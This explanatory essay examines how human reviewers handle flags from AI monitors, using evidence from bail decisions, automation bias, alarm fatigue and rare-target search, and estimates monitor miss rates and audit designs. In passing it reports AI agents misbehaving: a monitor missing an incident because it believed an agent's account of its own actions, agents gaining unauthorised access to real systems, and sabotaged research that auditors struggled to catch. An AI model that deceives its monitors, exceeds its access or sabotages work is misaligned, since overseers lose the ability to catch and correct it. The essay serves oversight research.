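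The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same scores, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the tool uses. Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Only a background in police work mattered, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. These results give little reason to think a company could choose good reviewers by their CVs or by how often they dismiss flags.

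The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the tool uses. The model captures the judges' habits, such as being hard on people who are already on probation. If the judges had followed those habits rigidly, both groups would have done slightly worse than the tool, by about the same amount. In reality, the stronger judges did better than they would have by following their habits, and the weaker judges did worse. The difference must come mainly from how they used information that the tool doesn't use, which is the private information that the case for human oversight relies on.

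Some mistakes by the weaker judges are visible in the reports. They were less willing than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, which does predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same scores, and they did especially badly when they set it. Money bail requires a guess about what the defendant can pay, and the report contains nothing about the defendant's finances. A judge who guesses wrong can end up releasing risky defendants who have savings and jailing safe ones who don't.

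The stronger judges more often released people on conditions that addressed a particular problem. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, 7 points more likely to order the defendant to stay away from someone, and 13 points more likely to require supervision.

Treatment and supervision may themselves prevent misconduct, so some of these judges' success may have come from what they did about the people they released rather than from choosing the right people to release. Similarly, a reviewer might dismiss a flag about a borrowed password but also have the password changed. Later records would then show few problems among that reviewer's dismissals, even if the reviewer was no better than anyone else at recognising misbehaviour.

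Weaker judges also became stricter after hearing an unrelated case involving a violent arrest. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the rate among stronger judges didn't fall. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 for white defendants. The extra strictness had no detectable effect on misconduct, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. A developer could look for a similar pattern in the weeks after a well-publicised incident, when reviewers might escalate flags on harmless behaviour that resembles it.

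Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they considered important when setting money bail, and 28 replied. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race. With so few replies, this is only suggestive, but it fits the court records.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite work in which doctors departed from the guidelines for a heart condition, mostly without a good medical reason. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. Doctors are probably not careless about their own families, so they may know when a guideline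 doesn't fit.

### When people can see the machine's mistake

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-abuse hotline, where staff use a tool that scores risk to help them decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For some calls, the tool displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used these errors to test whether the staff could tell good advice from bad. The staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they followed it less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

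The reason seems to be that the staff could look things up. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the tool had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and the staff could see the correct records. They also used their experience and outside information to forward some calls despite low scores.

The result is encouraging, but its scope is narrower than the bail study's. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the tool should have calculated, not necessarily one that was wrong about the child. Staff could be good at spotting miscalculated scores and still make things worse when they overrode correctly calculated ones.

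Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, notes that judges' overrides can systematically disadvantage Black or older defendants, while earlier research suggests that caseworkers' overrides in child welfare may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy. Riley thinks such contradictions leave it unclear what role human discretion should have.

Riley's own research, based on interviews with 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, suggests that courts also have plenty of faulty inputs. A manager in a rural county said that counties across her state calculated the PSA in different ways, some working from raw data with little guidance. In one part of Virginia, where the risk assessment includes an interview in jail, pretrial officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. The defendant then had no score, which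 a judge could take as a refusal to cooperate.

A judge with five minutes and a printed report is unlikely to discover any of this, whereas the hotline staff could open the family's file. The difference between the two fields may therefore depend more on whether reviewers can check the facts behind a score in time to use them than on the reviewers themselves.

Flags also differ in whether the reviewer can learn more than the monitor did. When an AI is flagged for using a password, the reviewer can sometimes ask the password's owner whether it had permission, much as the hotline staff could draw on other information. With a vaguer flag, the reviewer has to form an impression from the same transcript the monitor read, as a bail judge does from the report.

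### A judge who did better than the tool

The Dane County trial seems to contradict the bail study. Seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. Following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail for considerably more people. There was no clear difference in how often either approach would have given a signature bond to someone who then reoffended.

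The trial never let the PSA decide a case, so we only partly know how its decisions would have turned out when the judge disagreed with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the data. For needless cash bail, the whole range was unfavourable to the PSA.

Whether the judge or the PSA alone is preferable depends on how one weighs two kinds of mistake: a needless cash bail and a signature bond that ends in a new crime. The judge was clearly better if the first is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as the second. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting tested, even when one kind of mistake counted a hundred times as much as the other.

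One reason the judge came out ahead is that the PSA was harsher. In the cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%, according to counts reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A decision-maker who imposes cash bail more often will usually impose it needlessly more often, even if they are equally good at telling who is risky.

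Holding the release rate fixed is meant to solve this problem. In the mid-Atlantic study, the researchers adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so only the ordering of defendants could make a difference. The Dane County comparison used the county's existing threshold. The judge there may have been better than the PSA at assessing risk, or may just have had a more sensible idea of how much risk justifies cash bail, and the comparison doesn't show which.

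The PSA may also have been a weak predictor in Dane County, and the judge there had better information. Imai and colleagues report that the judge had a sworn police account of the incident in every case and, in some cases, heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, as in the mid-Atlantic city, it isn't surprising to find one elsewhere.

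Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule was for the judge to follow the PSA only when both scores were fairly high and the tool also warned of violence, which is a small minority of cases. Even showing the PSA only where it helped would have prevented only about one mistake per 100 cases. When they tested the language model Llama 3 in the PSA's place, it would also have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, though that model is now well out of date.

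For a developer, the two studies raise separate questions about whether a monitor gives the real cases the highest scores and whether its threshold for flagging a transcript is in the right place. If the threshold is too low, reviewers can be right to dismiss most flags and still be worse than the monitor at choosing which ones to dismiss.

### Applying the measure to reviewers

The measure also works for flags if dismissal replaces release. Suppose a monitor raises 200 flags, of which 20 are real. A reviewer dismisses 150 flags, including 6 of the real ones. The table compares the reviewer's choices with two other ways of choosing 150 flags to dismiss. All the numbers are invented.

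| How the 150 dismissals are chosen | Real cases lost | Share of dismissals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **By the reviewer** | 6 | 4.0% |
| **By the monitor's score, lowest first** | 4 | 2.7% |
| **At random** | 15 | 10.0% |

The reviewer is right about 96% of dismissals, which is far better than chance. But the company would have missed two fewer real cases if it had automatically closed the 150 flags with the lowest scores. The reviewer's Δ is 1.3 percentage points, and a positive value means the overrides made the results worse.

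To calculate this, the company needs a score for every flag and needs to know which flags were real. The second requirement is harder to meet than it was in the bail study. A court finds out how released defendants behave, so the judge's misconduct rate is known and only the algorithm's is missing. A company investigates the flags that reviewers escalate but normally learns nothing more about the ones they dismiss. So the company is missing both the 6 in the first row and the 4 in the second. It could have someone recheck the dismissals, or plant test cases whose answers it already knows.

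An organization that assigns flags to reviewers at random could also use the bail study's method, because each reviewer should receive about the same share of real cases. Suppose one reviewer escalates 50 of 200 flags and investigators confirm 14. A very cautious colleague escalates all 200 flags in a similar batch, and investigators confirm 20. The first reviewer therefore dismissed about 6 real cases. The colleague's batch also shows how many real cases would have been missed if the monitor's scores had decided which 150 flags to dismiss. If investigators confirmed 4 of the 150 lowest-scoring flags, the monitor would have missed 4.

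This method only works if somebody escalates nearly everything for a while and the company pays for the investigations. It also relies on the investigators, because if they fail to recognise some of the real cases, everyone will appear to have missed fewer than they did.

Chance differences between batches are a bigger obstacle. If 10% of flags are real, one batch of 200 might easily contain 12 real cases and another 28, so comparing two batches gives very weak evidence of how many real cases one reviewer missed. The company would have to combine many batches or find out which flags in that reviewer's batch were real.

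Even when the truth about every flag is known, 200 flags are enough to show only that the reviewer beats chance. Showing that a reviewer who misses 30% of real cases is worse than a monitor that misses 20% takes about 300 real cases, if the two tend to miss different ones. At the example's rate of one real case in ten flags, that means 3,000 flags, which would take a team that reads 50 transcripts a week more than a year. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

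A company is therefore unlikely to learn from ordinary flags which of its reviewers are in the best 10%. It can still learn about the team as a whole and about what good dismissals have in common. Suppose reviewers are nearly always right when they dismiss a password flag after finding a message that gave permission, but no better than the monitor when they judge by the tone of the agent's reasoning. The company could then require reviewers to find such a message before dismissing a password flag.

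It could also give the monitor access to the messages. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest, for courts, giving the algorithm the facts that the best judges use. The monitor would then stop raising many of the flags that reviewers had been right to dismiss. Reviewers would have less of an advantage on the remaining flags, so their overrides might become less accurate even as the whole system improved.

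## When people accept a wrong verdict or stop checking

Some judges err by overriding a good tool, but people can also err by agreeing with a machine when it is wrong. This can be an error of commission, such as escalating a harmless transcript because the monitor flagged it, or an error of omission, such as missing real misbehaviour because the monitor raised no flag. Researchers can measure both in experiments because they can plant the machine's mistakes and already know the right answers.

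### Following an aid in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, in which 80 students completed a series of short simulated flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, follow their position on a map and watch four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the map and gauges never were.

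In a study with 100 events, some students had an aid that failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions on another six. These students missed 41% of the unannounced events, whereas students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. The full results are in a report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*.

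Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. But someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 88, so the students did only about one event better than the aid alone.

On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. People can therefore rely too much on a machine even while underestimating it, if they feel that checking is no longer their job.

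Skitka's team then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Three made no difference to either kind of error: adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced errors of commission from 3.8 out of 6 under the normal training to 2.6, but had no effect on errors of omission.

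Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right that training does not prevent automation bias, though it can reduce one form of it. The students who knew about errors of omission made just as many, which is also a problem for the European AI Act's reliance on awareness.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, though they said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A developer should therefore be cautious about believing reviewers who say they never escalate on a monitor's flag alone.

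### Doctors with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

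| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 80% | 20% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81% | 25% |
| **Very experienced** | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better on images with wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group got more than half of them wrong. When a wrong suggestion made an image look more suspicious than it was, much as a false flag would, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than the other two groups.

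The drop of 60 percentage points in the first row overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying the figures directly to medical practice because the AI was simulated.

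*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings, some of which labelled a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged the scans with these false markings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the apparent lack of effect on very experienced readers could be due to who took part.

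Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors too, even when they choose whether to consult it. In a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% interval: 8 to 20 points).

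That average covers all six cases, so if the whole effect came from the three with wrong advice, the loss on those was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Participants used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so a newer model would mainly make such errors rarer.

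Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested a working AI system that made real mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later while able to see the AI's estimate. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer about whether the percentage was above 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

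The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, the experts accepted its advice more than 7% of the time. Their estimates were still more accurate on average with the AI than without it. As in the flight simulator, a machine can improve overall results while causing errors that people would not have made alone.

### What makes people check less

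A good track record can lead people to stop checking an AI's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

In one experiment, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functions, but participants still missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks with a defect. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to identify weak reviews.

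Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants found it in 12 of 24 cases. When they completed one correct task in between, they found it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

To test the effect of time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown. But in those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. Similarly, a hurried reviewer might escalate no more false alarms than usual but rely more on the monitor's assessment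 of how serious they are.

People also accept more errors when checking or correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction required extra work. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that users defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. This fits the example of the child-welfare screeners, who could open the family's records and resisted mistaken scores. In the programming experiment, participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and fewer than 6 where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have spent it on fixing the defect after they found it.

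Sharing responsibility may also weaken checking. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In her own study, two-person crews did no better or worse than single students. A flagged transcript passes through a monitor, an automated filter, a reviewer and perhaps an investigator, and each person may assume that somebody else has looked closely. A second reviewer probably adds more protection by judging the case without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

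### Why judges override more often

Judges in Dane County and Utah mostly kept to their own view when they would have disagreed with the tool, while radiologists got most images wrong after a wrong suggestion. The results differ partly because the mammography figures cover only cases where the machine was wrong, while the court figures average over all cases. Rosbach's pathologists can also be measured across all cases. They switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in 67 of 560 judgements, or 12%, whereas showing the Dane County judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The 12% leaves out any switches away from the AI, so the true gap between the two may be smaller.

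The rest of the difference between judges and students in a flight simulator may come from the judges' position. Judges have firm views about bail, decide familiar kinds of cases, and answer publicly for the results, which gives them reasons to resist a machine that the students don't have.

The experiments best support the part about firm views. Very experienced readers ignored the false aneurysm markings, and pathologists with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. But the very experienced radiologists' results show that firm views are only a partial defence.

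Familiarity explains less. Reading mammograms is routine work for a radiologist, and pilots train for engine fires, yet both groups followed wrong signals.

None of these experiments properly tests how being held responsible for the result affects reviewers, because no patient or passenger could come to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but evidence from the courts suggests that accountability can also increase deference. Judges in Kentucky became more lenient when a recommendation protected them from blame.

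Another difference is that judges have more to decide than what their tool predicts, so they can accept its prediction and still detain someone because of the charge. A radiologist and a mammography AI both classify the same image, so the radiologist has little reason to depart from the AI's suggestion unless they believe it is wrong. A reviewer deciding whether an agent misbehaved is also making much the same classification as the monitor, and has less settled views than an experienced judge. Both facts suggest that reviewers will defer more than judges do, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

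### Missed cases are the larger danger

In all these experiments, people who relied on the machine still had the evidence in front of them. The students could see the gauges, the radiologists had the whole image, and the programmers had the code. But reviewers normally don't open a transcript that the monitor has passed, so being more alert or better trained would not help them notice what is in it.

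Suppose agents misbehave in 50 transcripts in a month and the monitor flags 35 of them. A careless reviewer who dismisses 5 of those escalates 30, and a perfect reviewer escalates all 35, but neither sees the 15 that the monitor missed.

Accepting a false alarm wastes investigators' time and may delay a project, but the investigation gives them a chance to discover the mistake, whereas a missed case isn't investigated at all. False alarms can also lead to missed cases if a developer gets tired of them and raises the threshold for flagging.

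The cases that a monitor misses may also be unusually serious. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its offline monitor would probably have missed a serious incident because it accepted the agent's account of its own actions. If other monitors share this weakness, they will fail to flag the transcripts in which agents explain their misbehaviour most convincingly. A person might believe the same explanation, but could also check it against facts outside the transcript.

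Developers also rely on the absence of a flag in one-off investigations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company searched for misuse after discovering that the filters were off. A Claude model screened every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is good evidence about the flagged chats, but the conclusion about the millions of others depends on the screening model's accuracy.

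Omission matters less when a monitor misses very little, and the reviewers' own mistakes then become the bigger problem. A developer can't tell from flagged transcripts alone how much its monitor misses.

### Auditing transcripts that the monitor passed

People can estimate a monitor's miss rate by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts and counting the real cases. When Anthropic's researchers read Mythos Preview transcripts, they did not choose all of them at random, and they reported no miss rate.

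Even a small audit can reveal a serious weakness. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used automatic detectors to find messages in which people mistreated a chatbot. One author then read 29 messages that the detectors had passed and found mistreatment in four (14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 31%). The true uncertainty is greater because the 29 messages were not a simple random sample.

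An audit can also show where further checking would be most useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a pilot audit of 350 LinkedIn records, both flagged and unflagged, that a language model had labelled. The audit found 62 misses and 8 false positives. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the estimate was 22 misses for every false positive, so the next round of checking covered only unflagged records. A similar audit might show a developer whose reviewers read only flagged cases that most of the monitor's errors are in the unflagged ones.

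Serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer than either of these errors, which makes it harder to measure. If reviewers read 300 random unflagged transcripts and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged transcripts contain misbehaviour. In a million unflagged transcripts, there could still be almost 10,000 missed cases. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 transcripts, which would take more than eleven years at 50 a week.

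Auditors can learn more by sampling heavily where they expect misses. Suppose the agent ran into a permission barrier in 2,000 of 100,000 unflagged transcripts. The auditors read 200 of those 2,000, chosen at random, and find four real cases. That suggests about 40 cases in the 2,000, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 100. The auditors would still know little about the other 98,000 transcripts, so part of the sample should come from those.

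People may also fail to recognise misbehaviour when they read it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with full research records and AI-written audits could barely tell sabotaged work from honest work. A developer should therefore plant known cases in the sample to measure how many the auditors catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted cases (60%) and find four real ones, the sample probably contained about seven real cases. This correction works only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

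Planted cases could also test whether people who read a transcript are influenced by knowing that the monitor did not flag it. The developer would tell a random half of the auditors that the monitor had passed the transcripts and tell the other half nothing. If the auditors who knew caught 40% of the planted cases and the others caught 70%, the first group would be relying too much on the monitor. Auditors should then work without seeing its verdict. If both groups caught 70%, the developer's main problem would be that nobody opens transcripts the monitor has passed.

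## How rare misbehaviour and frequent false alarms affect reviewers

Because serious misbehaviour is rare, auditors have to read many unflagged transcripts, and even a very accurate monitor can be wrong about most of what it flags. The largest numerical difference between courts and AI oversight is how often the bad outcome occurs. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 16% of the defendants whom judges released missed a court date or faced a new arrest, whereas serious misbehaviour by an AI agent may occur once in many thousands or even millions of transcripts.

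### Why most flags are false

The base rate of misbehaviour is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that contain it. Suppose a developer has one million transcripts, and 10 of them contain serious misbehaviour. Its monitor flags 80% of those 10 and 0.1% of the harmless transcripts. That produces 8 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for any base rate:

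odds that a flagged transcript is real = odds before the flag × (share of real cases flagged ÷ share of harmless transcripts flagged)

Before the flag, the odds that a transcript contains misbehaviour are 1 to 100,000. The monitor flags 80% of real cases and 0.1% of harmless transcripts, so a flag multiplies the odds by 800, to 1 to 125. Suppose a second filter then discards 95% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones. It keeps 5% of the false flags and 90% of the correct ones, so the odds for a flag that remains are 18 times higher, or about 1 to 7.

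| Stage | Real cases | Harmless transcripts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All transcripts** | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| **After the monitor** | 8 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
| **After the second filter** | about 7 | about 50 | 13% |

A reviewer who escalates 90% of real cases and 10% of false alarms would send investigators about 6 real cases and 5 false alarms from the filtered queue. Without the filter, the same reviewer would send them about 7 real cases and 100 false alarms.

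If 16% of transcripts contained misbehaviour, the same monitor would produce 128,000 correct flags and 840 false ones. A reviewer could accept every flag and be right more than 99% of the time. But developers don't know their base rate. If one transcript in a million contained misbehaviour, rather than ten, the filtered queue would hold about 50 false alarms and, on average, less than one real case.

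Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems and found four incidents, which comprised seven runs. That is one run in about 69 million transcripts, or one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed.

These figures don't give a base rate for misbehaviour in general. The search found no other cases as severe as the four incidents, but milder misbehaviour could be much more common. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so its 9.2 million flags are weak evidence of how often a monitor raises false alarms. But there were too many flagged transcripts for people to have taken Claude's place. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would have needed about 3,500 years. If Claude had wrongly passed on even one transcript in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read.

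Searching a smaller set of transcripts makes the work manageable but can miss important cases. Anthropic had earlier scanned only about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to find those transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the fourth incident among the missed transcripts in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR.

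### Why people miss what they rarely see

Trusting the machine usually gave the right answer in the flight-simulator and mammography experiments, but it usually gives the wrong one when most flags are false. Studies of visual search, in which people look for a target in a series of images, suggest that reviewers who see mostly false flags will miss some real cases of misbehaviour.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were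 cancers, and missed only 12%.

All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in normal work, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The laboratory also differed from the clinic because the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues think this should have made them less motivated, though being tested can also make people more attentive.

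Laboratory studies can vary the base rate alone, and they show a similar effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

After the second filter, 13% of the flags in the invented example are real, which is much better than 1%. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets even when targets appear in a tenth of the images. A particular kind of misbehaviour may also be far rarer than misbehaviour as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches from a phone game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's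 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who are good at spotting misused passwords might similarly overlook an agent that tampers with its own evaluation, if such tampering is much rarer.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner and partly because they want stronger evidence before reporting something unlikely. Their minds also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and consider mind wandering the main cause (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

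Reviewers are right, up to a point, to want stronger evidence, since most flags are false. But how much evidence they should require also depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a real case is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, a reviewer should escalate anything with more than about a 2% chance of being real. In the filtered queue, a flag has a 13% chance of being real before anyone has read the transcript, so the reviewer should dismiss it only after finding good evidence that it is harmless.

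A monitor that points to a suspicious step spares the reviewer much of the searching, so ending the search too soon may matter less when reviewing flags than when reading mammograms. It would still matter if the monitor pointed to a harmless step and the real problem was elsewhere in the transcript. The tendency to want more evidence would probably affect reviewers in both cases.

### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

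People respond less to an alarm when it has often been false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) distinguishes this from the effect of missed events, which make people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence. By this account, a monitor with many false alarms would lead reviewers to dismiss more flags but would not make them more suspicious of unflagged transcripts.

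Frequent false alarms do not always make people less responsive in real work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were following the traffic themselves. The finding may not apply to reviewers of AI transcripts, who usually know nothing about a transcript until the monitor flags it.

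The false-alarm share can also be much higher than the 47% in the study by Wickens and colleagues. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a system in western Africa in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts were false. That is close to the 99% in the invented example before filtering, and the Wickens study doesn't show how people respond at that level.

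More evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about possibly dangerous prescriptions and records how they respond. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors' average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Experts who checked the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. They judged most overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but for drug interaction warnings the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

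A high override rate can therefore be the right response to a poor alarm. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit, so a doctor who overrode the other ten might be making no mistakes. That proportion is similar to the one in the invented queue, where one flag in eight is real.

But doctors do sometimes override alerts they should have followed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides and judged 32% of them inappropriate, including some that put patients at risk of heart damage or a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may not apply to other providers.

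In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why people stop responding to alerts. One is overload, in which too many alerts arrive together for people to pick out the useful ones. The other is habituation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians, who received about 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations over three and a half years.

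The results supported overload as an explanation. For each additional reminder that clinicians typically received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were not less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

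The clinicians in these comparisons may differ in other ways, and habituation may still affect responses to some alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. If overload is the main problem for reviewers too, ten flags with the same harmless cause may do more damage than ten unrelated ones, and a developer could help by grouping the repeated flags into one case.

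### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If a reviewer's attention is limited, showing them more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a guard that checks a coding agent's actions before they run and either allows them or holds them for a person to approve. Holding too few actions lets dangerous ones through, but holding too many tires the person, who then approves dangerous actions without noticing.

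Turan used a simulated reviewer and no human participants. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases, called the capacity, and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable after 50 cases and reaches the minimum after 65.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to hold | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard holds everything |
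|---|---|---|---|
| **10 cases** | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| **25 cases** | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| **50 cases** | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The study of reminders in primary care gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because clinicians who handled more visits did not accept fewer reminders. Acceptance depended instead on how many reminders arrived at once.

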